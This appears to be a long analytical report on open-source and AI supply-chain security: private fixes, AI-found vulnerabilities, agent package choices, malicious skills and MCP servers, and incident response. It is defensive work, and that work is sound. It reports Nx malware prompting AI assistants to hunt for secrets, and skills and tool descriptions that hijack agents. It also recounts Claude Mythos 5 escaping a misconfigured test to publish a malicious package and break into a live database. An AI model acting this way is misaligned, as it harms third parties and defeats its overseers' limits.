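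In October, LiteLLM tried giving enterprise customers a fix before publishing it, for a critical flaw that let a stranger take over a gateway as its administrator. It put corrected versions in a private registry on 6 October and gave these customers credentials to download them. It published the fix and the advisory on 27 October. LiteLLM called the trial a success, but the trial ran a week longer than planned because the company struggled to make sure every affected customer knew about the fix and had installed it.

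LiteLLM also had to build, test and publish every release twice, and its release engineers spent most of those three weeks copying fixes into older versions and testing them. The malicious release of 21 October came during this period, after LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule partly to make this copying easier. The private fix may therefore have added to the pressure that made the public releases less secure. The attacker also controlled LiteLLM's GitHub organisation for much of the trial and could have read the private fix if LiteLLM kept it there.

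Fairness was not much of a problem in this trial because the flaw affected only gateways with an enterprise licence. It would be a bigger problem if a future flaw affected everyone, because paying customers could update safely while people using the free version stayed exposed without knowing it. An attacker could also become a customer, or steal a customer's credentials, and compare the corrected version with the old one.

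The argument for private fixes is that immediate publication also treats users unequally, since companies with staff on call can update within hours while a volunteer project may take weeks. A short private period could reduce the total number of victims if most exposed gateways belonged to paying customers, but if most belonged to free users, it would mainly delay their protection. LiteLLM has promised to keep publishing every security fix and says it is considering how to include open-source users. At a minimum, it could tell everyone in advance when it will release a fix for a severe flaw, without describing the flaw, so that free users could have someone ready to install it.

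## Has AI helped attackers or defenders of open-source software more?

AI has helped defenders find far more flaws in open-source code than they can fix, and it has made attacks faster and cheaper. Nobody has measured the harm AI has caused and prevented well enough to say which side has gained more overall. Defenders lack enough people to check and repair code, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. This probably favours attackers for now, at least against projects run by a few volunteers.

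### From a contest to real projects

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. DARPA reported that the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them. The average task cost about $152.

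The contest left out much of the work of fixing software because the teams didn't have to persuade a volunteer to accept a patch or wait for users to install it. In October 2025, Google said its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to real open-source projects in six months, with people reviewing each one. Google had said in July that its Big Sleep agent found a flaw in the database program SQLite that attackers were about to exploit. That is about the best result a defender can hope for, but most discoveries are harder to value because nobody knows whether an attacker would have found the same flaw.

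### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, so they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Outsiders can't check most of these, because the partners were largely examining their own products.

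Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. The table compares the totals for May with the November totals in Anthropic (2026). Coopersmith (2026) shared some of the May totals with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
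| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of these flaws will never need a patch, because the maintainers rejected the report or had already fixed the problem.

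Most of the 37,966 possible flaws are still unchecked. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 by November and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that this rate covers only about 17% of the findings. The rate also counts flaws that someone had already reported and those that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers, and Anthropic says it and the firms lack the capacity to report the rest faster. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

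The model also tends to overstate the severity of flaws. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62.4%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

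Garrity, who has become one of the project's main critics, works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 added since September, based on the status column of Anthropic's list of individual findings. Anthropic's dashboard, which includes every fix Anthropic knows maintainers have released, rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. The dashboard is the better measure of repairs, but even by its count, maintainers have patched only about one in eight reported flaws.

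VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the flaws aren't very useful to attackers. That may be right, but attackers exploit few vulnerabilities of any kind, and successful early fixes would also keep the number low. VulnCheck's count of findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates is more worrying. It rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. If other researchers are finding the same flaws while reports wait in a queue, attackers can find them too.

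### Better models or more searching?

The number of flaws found rose sharply when Mythos Preview appeared, but that doesn't show that the model was much better than earlier ones at finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 large organisations published 262% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in May than in a typical month of 2025. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

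Epoch AI therefore concluded in June that the practical gain in discovery was unclear. Part of its evidence came from curl, a program and library for transferring data, which has billions of installations. Several AI scanners had already checked curl when Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in it. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Curl is unusually well examined, so the model may have helped more elsewhere. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages over earlier models in discovery are fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. This is compatible with Garrity's figures, because a model can rate severity more accurately than earlier models and still rate it too high.

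The jump in skill was clearer for exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Defenders benefit from this skill too, because a working attack can confirm that a suspected flaw is real. But they still have to write a fix, test it and get users to install it, while an attacker can use the working attack as it is.

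### Why the fixes lag behind

Curl has been unusually open about how the reports have affected its maintainers. In September 2025 it was receiving three or four security reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, and six other experienced maintainers assessed them, and most of the reports did not describe a security problem.

Some of the AI-written reports at that time were entirely made up. The slides for the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describe one that named a nonexistent function and included a fake record of a crash. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying bounties for reports so that people would have less reason to submit chatbot output without checking it.

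Invented reports have since become much less common, but the maintainers now have more work because they receive many accurate ones. About ten a day arrived over one weekend in October 2026 and the days that followed, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That is roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier, although the week was exceptionally busy.

An accurate report takes longer to handle than an obvious fake. Stenberg says that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding whether they matter for security, so someone may have to spend hours or days working that out. Once the maintainers have confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects some people's advice that curl ignore anything that involved AI, because many of the flaws are real and ignoring them would leave curl's users vulnerable.

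Ending a bounty can discourage careless reports, but it also removes a reason for skilled researchers to look for flaws. LiteLLM's bounty programme brought in the report of CVE-2026-42208, the flaw that attackers tried to exploit in April. Bounties also pay people for finding flaws, which AI has made easy, while the volunteers who have to assess and repair those flaws may get nothing.

curl made a more drastic change on 26 October, when it began asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public and only high and critical ones in private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the number of reports had pushed all the key maintainers close to their limits, and that opening the process lets anyone help to assess a flaw or write the advisory. More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so the change removes most of the private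 work.

The drawback of curl's policy is that attackers can read about a minor flaw before there is a fix. That used to be a fairly small risk, but Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies in Project Glasswing, both reported that Mythos Preview had combined several low-severity flaws into a serious attack. The policy is still reasonable if nobody would otherwise get to the reports. But a company that uses curl should read curl's public list of issues and not assume that a flaw rated "low" can wait indefinitely.

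Curl also signed up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that has sent reports to participating projects since October. On 5 November the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in a single email. The scanner rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and one as medium, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). Many of the reports came with a suggested patch. VulnCheck wrote a few days later that curl had published 34 of the reports. Of those, curl had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine.

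Curl had accepted about a quarter of the reports it had judged, far below 94.2%. The security firms decide whether a bug is real, while curl's maintainers decide whether it endangers users. An outside firm also may not have checked the reports before curl received them. Curl's lower rate is the better guide to how much work a scan creates for maintainers.

Flaws are repaired much faster when the owner of the code pays for the work. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool that companies use on their own software, customers patched over 2,100 flaws with the help of a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7. By the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The two groups of flaws may not have been equally serious, but Anthropic plausibly explains the gap by noting that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend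 on volunteers and a longer disclosure process. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting.

### Sending people and patches

Patch the Planet, which the security firm Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, tries to supply the missing labour. Its engineers search a project's code with AI models, check the results themselves and write fixes with the maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week they worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of bugs and publicly proposed 64 changes, of which the maintainers had merged 37. AI systems rely on several of these projects, including Python, PyPI and Sigstore.

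The 58% merged share isn't comparable with Glasswing's 12%, because many of the changes added tests or features rather than fixing a vulnerability, and the projects had agreed to take part. But the first week suggests that maintainers can act quickly on good reports. The developers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, wrote and merged eight security fixes within hours of a private report.

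The engineers' time still limits the work. They estimate that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, took less than a day to build a testing system that would have taken one of their specialists two to three weeks. More of the effort now went into confirming findings, correcting their severity and writing patches that maintainers would accept. They found that models rated everything as critical unless the project had written down which attacks it tries to prevent and how it ranks them. Maintainers can reduce false alarms by publishing such a document, which takes far less work than answering the reports one by one.

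LiteLLM joined later. Trail of Bits looked for new flaws in its gateway, sorted through reports from independent researchers and proposed patches. When LiteLLM announced that the review was over, it expected to release the fixes over the following three to four weeks, with those for the most severe flaws going to its private registry first. It hasn't said how many flaws there were. The review won't make anyone's gateway safer until the fixes are released.

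### What attackers have gained

Attackers used AI on their victims' machines in the August 2025 attack on Nx, a set of JavaScript build tools. The malicious release looked for AI coding assistants on the developer's computer and told them to search for files that might contain passwords or keys. Wiz, which studied the stolen data, reported that this worked in hundreds of cases, although some assistants refused. The attackers didn't need a powerful model of their own, because the victims had installed one and given it access to their files.

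In 2026 Amazon also described the use of AI in malicious packages that it tied to North Korea. Such evidence shows that attackers use AI, but not how many attacks would have failed without it. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM got in with stolen credentials, which would have worked just as well before language models existed.

AI may matter more for attacks on accidental flaws. Maintainers normally keep a flaw secret until they have a fix, but they often leave public clues, such as a code change or a discussion of a strange crash. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn these clues into working attacks, which makes the secrecy less useful. The short gaps between disclosure and attack, which make long waiting periods risky, are consistent with his argument, but they began before the newest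 models appeared.

Controlled tests give a better idea of what the models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and measures how far a model can get into them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones. According to Anthropic, it was the first to complete both of the institute's simulations. It completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten, as Epoch AI notes. These results date from spring 2026, and newer models may do better.

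The institute builds a chain of weaknesses into each simulation, and the model has to find and follow the whole chain by itself. The results are good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack without human help, but they don't measure its chance of success against a real company, whose network may have no such chain. How often criminals can use this ability depends on how well developers' safeguards hold and on when someone releases an equally capable model without safeguards.

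### The package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded

An AI model has also carried out an attack through PyPI without any attacker asking it to. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it with hacking exercises that require it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. An outside partner misconfigured one of these exercises, so Claude Mythos 5 could reach the real internet even though its instructions said it had no internet access. The model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of this incident and three others.

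Someone at the fictional target company regularly installed a Python package, according to a document in the exercise. Nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI. The model set out to register the name, publish malicious code under it and wait for the target to install the package. This plan resembles the torchtriton attack of 2022. The model spent most of the session getting an account. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number before registering with a disposable email address.

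The model then published three versions of the package, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that automatically install new packages in isolated environments to examine them. One company's scanner exposed its login credentials during the installation, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another package when the session ran out of time.

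If Anthropic is right about the 15 computers, no ordinary developer installed the package. But the model got into a security company through the tool meant to protect it, much as TeamPCP had reached LiteLLM through the Trivy scanner. PyPI's registration checks delayed the model for hours but didn't stop it.

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as part of a simulation. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models said. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

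Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it was, but didn't significantly change its behaviour. An explicit statement that the host was on the live internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

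Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and was reckless about harm in pursuit of its task. Anthropic considered this the most worrying of the incidents, though it found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the exercise. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true in this test.

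This is Anthropic's account of its own model, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate. The explanation of the model's reasoning is harder to accept than the sequence of events, because it rests on reruns and on other models' judgements. The events matter more to anyone who runs a registry, because a model completed every step of a package attack by itself, and the attack depended on only one human mistake, a badly configured test.

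### Who gains, now and later

Anthropic expects attackers to have an opportunity while AI finds flaws faster than people fix them, but it expects developers to eventually use the same models to catch flaws before they release the code. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a commercial interest in this forecast, but the reasoning is sound if several assumptions hold.

One assumption is that projects fix flaws faster than they create them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project contains 100 flaws that current models can find, its maintainers fix ten a month, and new code adds four a month. Clearing the backlog would take about 17 months, or about 11 if the project scanned new code before release and so added only one flaw a month. If new code added 12 a month, the backlog would keep growing however good the scanner was. Curl's experience gives some reason for concern. The project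 has seen a steep rise in proposed changes that people wrote with AI, not all of them good, and now limits each contributor to two open proposals so that its maintainers can check them properly.

Defenders also need access to models at least as good as the attackers'. Anthropic has tried to arrange this by restricting its strongest models. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that companies can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the results, but can't use the model directly. This gives defenders a head start, which is useful only if they repair the flaws before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, but the credits pay for more scanning when many projects are already short of people to handle the results.

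A fix protects only the users who install it, so in the short run the defenders who benefit most are companies with staff who can scan their own code and update quickly. Small projects get more reports of flaws but no more help handling them, and users who rarely update become easier targets each time a public fix reveals another flaw.

The long-run hope also applies only to accidental flaws. A project can in principle find and fix most of the accidental flaws that a given generation of models can detect, but attackers can always write new malicious releases.

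## How should the packages and tools that AI agents choose be screened?

Coding agents often pick and install packages by themselves. They reliably notice some kinds of bad package but miss others almost every time, so a company should check their choices automatically before any new code runs. It should also keep most secrets out of the agent's reach. Agents also take tools and written instructions from strangers, and a scanner that examines only code can't judge those properly.

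### When an agent does the installing

Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up a project she has just downloaded. The agent reads its files, works out which packages the project needs and installs them within seconds, using her account. She might have paused at an odd name or an unfamiliar download address, but the agent may not. Any malicious code in a package can then read whatever she can, including her cloud keys and access tokens.

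In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested which bad packages agents catch. They prepared Python projects whose files led to a bad package in one of 12 ways. They gave the projects to nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that carries out the model's commands, and asked only for a working installation.

The agents almost always corrected an obviously misspelt name. They had more trouble with names that differed from the real one only in a small detail, such as a missing hyphen. The coding tool Cursor installed these in 28 of 30 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. When a project pointed to an unknown package server on the internet, three combinations refused every time and the other six never did. No combination refused a version with a known vulnerability in any of 270 runs, although the models could describe the same vulnerabilities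 when asked.

Detection depended on the harness as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted package server on the developer's own machine in all ten runs through Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 through GitHub's Copilot. When the server was on the internet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in no runs through Claude Code and in all ten through Copilot. A company should therefore test the exact combination of model and harness it uses, especially because newer models have come out since these tests in mid-2026.

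Bagmar and Saraf didn't test people on the same projects, so their results can't show that agents are worse than developers. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared changes that agents and people proposed on GitHub. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A corrected version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. But the human proposals contained nearly ten dependency changes each and the agents' fewer than two, so agents and people were probably doing different kinds of work.

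Agents sometimes choose outdated package versions because they rely on memory. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 programming tasks that called for a package without naming one. It chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 usable runs (29%). Thirty of those runs involved GitHub Actions, where the agent wrote the version from memory every time. It never chose an outdated version for PyPI or npm, mainly because it used installers that look up the latest release.

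### Invented package names

Models also write the names of packages that don't exist. Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish malware under them, an attack known as slopsquatting.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first large study of the problem. The researchers gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers collected the install commands, asked each model which packages its code needed, and compared the package names with lists from PyPI and npm.

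Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist, and these included 205,474 different names. On average, the commercial models invented 5.2% of their names and the open ones 21.7%. An attacker needs an invented name that will come up again, and many did. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%.

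Those models date from 2023 and 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Their rates of invented package names ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, about the same as those of the best commercial models in the earlier study. The comparison isn't exact, because Churilov took names only from install commands and import lines and didn't ask the models for a list.

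All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. But these names were less than 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) also found that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes.

Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. At least one of the packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, so there may have been more attacks. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had already found and removed malware. Registries can block likely names in advance, but PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules still left 41 of the reported names open to registration.

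The models Churilov tested answered without looking anything up, but an agent can check whether a package exists. In a control test by Bagmar and Saraf, a project used the task-scheduling library Celery, but its documentation didn't name the package. All seven models worked out the right name in every run, though Celery is an easy case because it is so well known. Checking that a package exists stops helping once an attacker has registered the name. The check therefore also needs to cover the package's age, how many people use it and whether the real project links to it.

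### Tool servers and skills

Agents can also use tool servers, which connect them to things like a calendar or a database. Most of these servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) explains that each server gives the agent a list of tools with a plain-language description of each. The model uses the descriptions to decide which tool to call and what information to send it. Someone who writes a misleading description can therefore influence the agent before any of the tool's code runs.

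A skill is a folder of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts for the agent to run. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, give the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets. The last step of its instructions is to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. This attack needs no harmful script, so a scanner that examines only code would find nothing. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that a skill can also use all the access the agent already has without declaring what it will use.

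Both kinds of attack have happened. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that was supposed to be a calculator but had a script that gave an attacker control of the user's computer. In September 2025, Koi Security reported a malicious tool server, the npm package postmark-mcp, which let agents send email. It had worked normally for 15 versions before a new one began sending a hidden copy of every message to an outside address.

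### How many are malicious

Surveys of skills in 2026 reached very different figures, mainly because they counted different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used automatic analysis and a language model to look for risky patterns, including accidental flaws. On a hand-labelled sample, 86.7% of its alarms were correct. Liu and colleagues ran suspicious skills on isolated machines with fake credentials, then manually reviewed the 762 that did something worrying. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of seven registries and a manual review of every flagged skill. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examined whether flagged skills made sense within the GitHub projects they came from.

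| Survey | Skills collected | Flawed or flagged | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | 26.1% | About 5% suspected |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 4.4% | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 0.4% | 400 (0.27%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 | 6% to 46.8%, depending on the marketplace | 15 of 2,887 flagged cases still suspicious |

The two surveys that confirmed cases by hand found about one malicious skill in 630 and one in 375, but even these figures depend on judgement. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills from Liu and colleagues and found clear malicious intent in only 95. They considered 34 harmless and the rest risky or unclear.

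The result from Holzbauer and colleagues is good evidence that marketplaces raise far too many alarms, but it doesn't show that the other 2,872 cases are harmless, because an attacker could write a whole project to match a malicious skill. The method also needs a GitHub project to examine, but ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, hosts its skills itself.

The largest known attack of this kind was ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub that came to light in February 2026. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, but only 193 remained after duplicates were removed. Of the 703, 86% required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first, so controlling what agents can install would help against most of them.

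Holzbauer and colleagues also found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an outsider could have taken over. Marketplaces listed 121 skills from these repositories, including one with more than 1,000 installations.

Surveys of tool servers have mostly looked for flaws and unexpected changes. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that tests of 414 servers on the public internet found 68 vulnerabilities, in at most about one server in six. About 92% of the servers did not use OAuth, a common way to control access, though a server that only provides public information may not need it.

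*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 21,643 servers in MCP's public registry. Among those with several versions, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, 40.6% had done so silently, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these changes may be ordinary updates, but a user would get no more notice of a malicious one.

### What skill scanners catch

Marketplaces scan skills automatically, but some scanners flag so many skills that users can't learn much from the warnings. On ClawHub, Nvidia's scanner advised against installing 45.8% of the skills for which Yang and colleagues collected results.

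In a test of six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, the best overall was skill-vetter, a community tool run with the Qwen3.6 model. It missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. The best scanner that a marketplace uses missed 4.9% but wrongly flagged 17.8%. If 200 of 100,000 skills were malicious, which is close to the rates in the hand-checked surveys, skill-vetter would catch 186 and wrongly flag about 6,300, so only about 3% of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

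Many false alarms concern actions that sound dangerous but are part of the skill's job, such as reading the key for the service it connects to. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library in which 11 skills had critical warnings, eight of them for such actions. Scanners also missed attacks they had partly detected. In some cases, the language model found the harmful instruction but rated it as minor or outside the scanner's scope.

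A skill can be correctly rated "clean" and still do things a company wouldn't want to allow. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examined 29,257 skills that every scanner had rated clean and found 705 with instructions for actions that the paper's policy would forbid. One publisher was responsible for 506 of them, so the problem was less widespread than the total suggests. But a company still needs to control what an agent does when it follows a skill, even one that scanners rated clean.

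### The dispute over MCP's software kit

When an MCP server runs on the user's own computer, the agent's settings include the command that starts it, and Anthropic's software kit for MCP runs that command. In 2026 the company OX Security argued that this was a critical flaw, because an attacker who could change the settings could run any command on the machine.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* estimates the exposure at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. OX Security repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the kit, but Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". According to PolicyLayer's *Anthropic MCP STDIO RCE*, Anthropic considers the design a secure default and expects developers who use the kit to check what goes into the command. Some projects that use the kit have corrected their own code, but the kit hasn't changed.

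The argument resembles the one over Ray, whose makers also said the software was meant to run submitted code. A kit that starts local servers has to run some command, so Anthropic's position is reasonable for settings that only the user can edit. It is weaker for the many applications built on the kit, because each developer has to remember the same precaution, and some evidently didn't. OX Security's largest figures measure how widely people use the kit, not how many systems let a stranger change the settings. The company identified about 7,000 publicly accessible servers, not all of which are necessarily exploitable.

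Whichever side is right, a company that uses the kit should treat the settings file as code and accept changes only from people it trusts. It should also run local servers in isolation.

### Approved lists and checks at installation

The most direct control is to let the agent's machine download packages only from the company's internal mirror. A package name that the agent invents then fails to install, and a project's files can't make the agent download from an unknown server. This should stop the attacks through untrusted sources that most agents missed, although this is inferred from how installers work, not from a trial with agents. An approved list of skills should record the hash of every file, because the ownership of a skill's repository can change.

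Companies that want to give agents more freedom can check each installation just before it runs. Several harnesses support hooks, small programs that run at fixed points whatever the model decides. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a hook that checks a package's name, age, source and known vulnerabilities. It blocked 10 of the 11 attacks they tried, and its name and source checks wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most popular PyPI packages. It missed a package suggested in an error message, which all the agents had refused on their own. However, the researchers built the hook with these attacks in mind, and it doesn't cover every way of installing a package.

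Telling the agent to be careful works less consistently. With OpenAI's Codex, the most detailed warning about package sources raised detection of a hidden source from 0% to 93%. The same warning had no effect on vulnerable versions, which it didn't mention.

YUL, the hook that Sharma and colleagues built, blocks outdated and nonexistent packages and gives the agent the latest version number. Claude Opus 5.5 corrected its choice in 39 of the 42 runs in which it first picked an old version. DeepSeek's model sometimes treated the hook's message as a possible attack because the message mentioned versions released after the model was trained.

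A rule that always requires the latest release also defeats a waiting period. Such a rule could have pushed an agent adding LiteLLM on the morning of 21 October towards the malicious version. A company could keep the hook but have it require the newest version that has passed the waiting period and has no known serious flaw.

### Isolation and narrow credentials

Isolation limits the damage when a check fails. The agent can work in a container that holds the project but not the developer's login keys or browser passwords, and that can contact only the services the task requires. Some systems also save the state of the files before a risky command so that the user can undo it, but restoring files can't recover a stolen key. Isolation fails if it is set up incorrectly, as it was in the test that let Claude Mythos 5 reach the real PyPI.

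The agent will still need some credentials. A thief could do much less with a token that can only propose changes to one repository than with the owner's token on LiteLLM's exposed agent platform. Making the token expire after an hour also helps, but narrow permissions matter more because malware can use a token within seconds. People should also keep keys out of the skills they write, since Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working credentials in published skills.

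### Pinned tools and human approval

Many programs restart a registered MCP server whenever the computer starts, without asking the user again, according to *MCP-DPT* (2026). A company can pin the server's package and record a hash of each tool description. If either changes, it can block the tool until someone has reviewed the change. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) found that 409 of 2,660 coding-agent set-ups (15.4%) left an MCP package unpinned or approved a broad range of commands in advance. Pinning gives less protection when the server runs on someone else's machine, because its owner can change the code without changing the description. In that case, the company has to limit what data the agent can send to the server.

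Human approval restores the pause that a developer might have made, but only if the person reads the request. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. The developer would see a dangerous request about once every 200 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. The broad advance approvals in those set-ups may partly reflect fatigue from reviewing so many requests, though some developers probably just wanted the agent to work faster.

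A company can reduce the number of approval requests by letting routine commands run in isolation and asking the developer only about unusual steps, such as adding a package that isn't on the approved list or using a publishing credential. The request should show the package's source, age and number of users, taken directly from the registry, because the agent's explanation may repeat what an attacker wrote in the project's files.

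## How do defences adapt to new threats, and how can that be tested?

A security team adapts by changing its defences in response to each threat report. It can test a change by asking someone who knows about it to try to get past it. In several incidents in 2026, defences failed because companies had not finished replacing stolen credentials, though they believed they had. There is little evidence on how many incidents this process prevents.

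### One turn of the loop

Suppose the company with the parental-leave chatbot had installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 and learned that it was malicious when PyPI froze the release at 13:23 UTC on 21 October. The team searches its inventories and finds the version on the chatbot's gateway and on a test server. It disconnects both machines, copies their disks for the investigation and stops automatic builds. It then revokes every secret the two machines could read, including the AI provider keys, and gives new ones only to rebuilt machines.

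Next, the team finds that the release got in because the gateway's build always installed the latest version. The team pins LiteLLM and sets a waiting period for new releases. Someone could accidentally remove the waiting period later, so the team also adds an automatic test that tries to install a release published the same day and raises an alarm if the installation succeeds.

Finally, the team revises its threat model, which is its list of what attackers might want and how they could get it. In the old version, the team assumed that a signed release from the genuine project was safe. Smith and Ingram point out that attackers may also want to slow an AI system down, flood it with false positives or make it less accurate, aims that ordinary security assessments often overlook. A tampered gateway could delay or alter the chatbot's answers, so the team might start checking a sample of answers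 and response times every day.

Speed matters most in the first half of this process. The LiteLLM attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials by about 16:10, so the company would have had less than three hours to find the affected machines and revoke their secrets.

### Measuring the response

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, has published a timeline detailed enough to measure its response to a real attack. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), malicious TanStack code ran on the company's build machines on 11 May. The company replaced the credentials it thought were exposed but missed one. An attacker used that credential to copy all the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs did not pay. The security company Mandiant later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with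 the code delivered to users.

The table compares Grafana Labs' times with possible targets for the chatbot team.

| Interval | Grafana Labs | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| Threat report to a full list of affected systems | Not published | 15 minutes |
| First known misuse of a credential to the security team hearing of it | 49 hours | 1 hour |
| First warning to confirmed compromise | 9 hours | 45 minutes |
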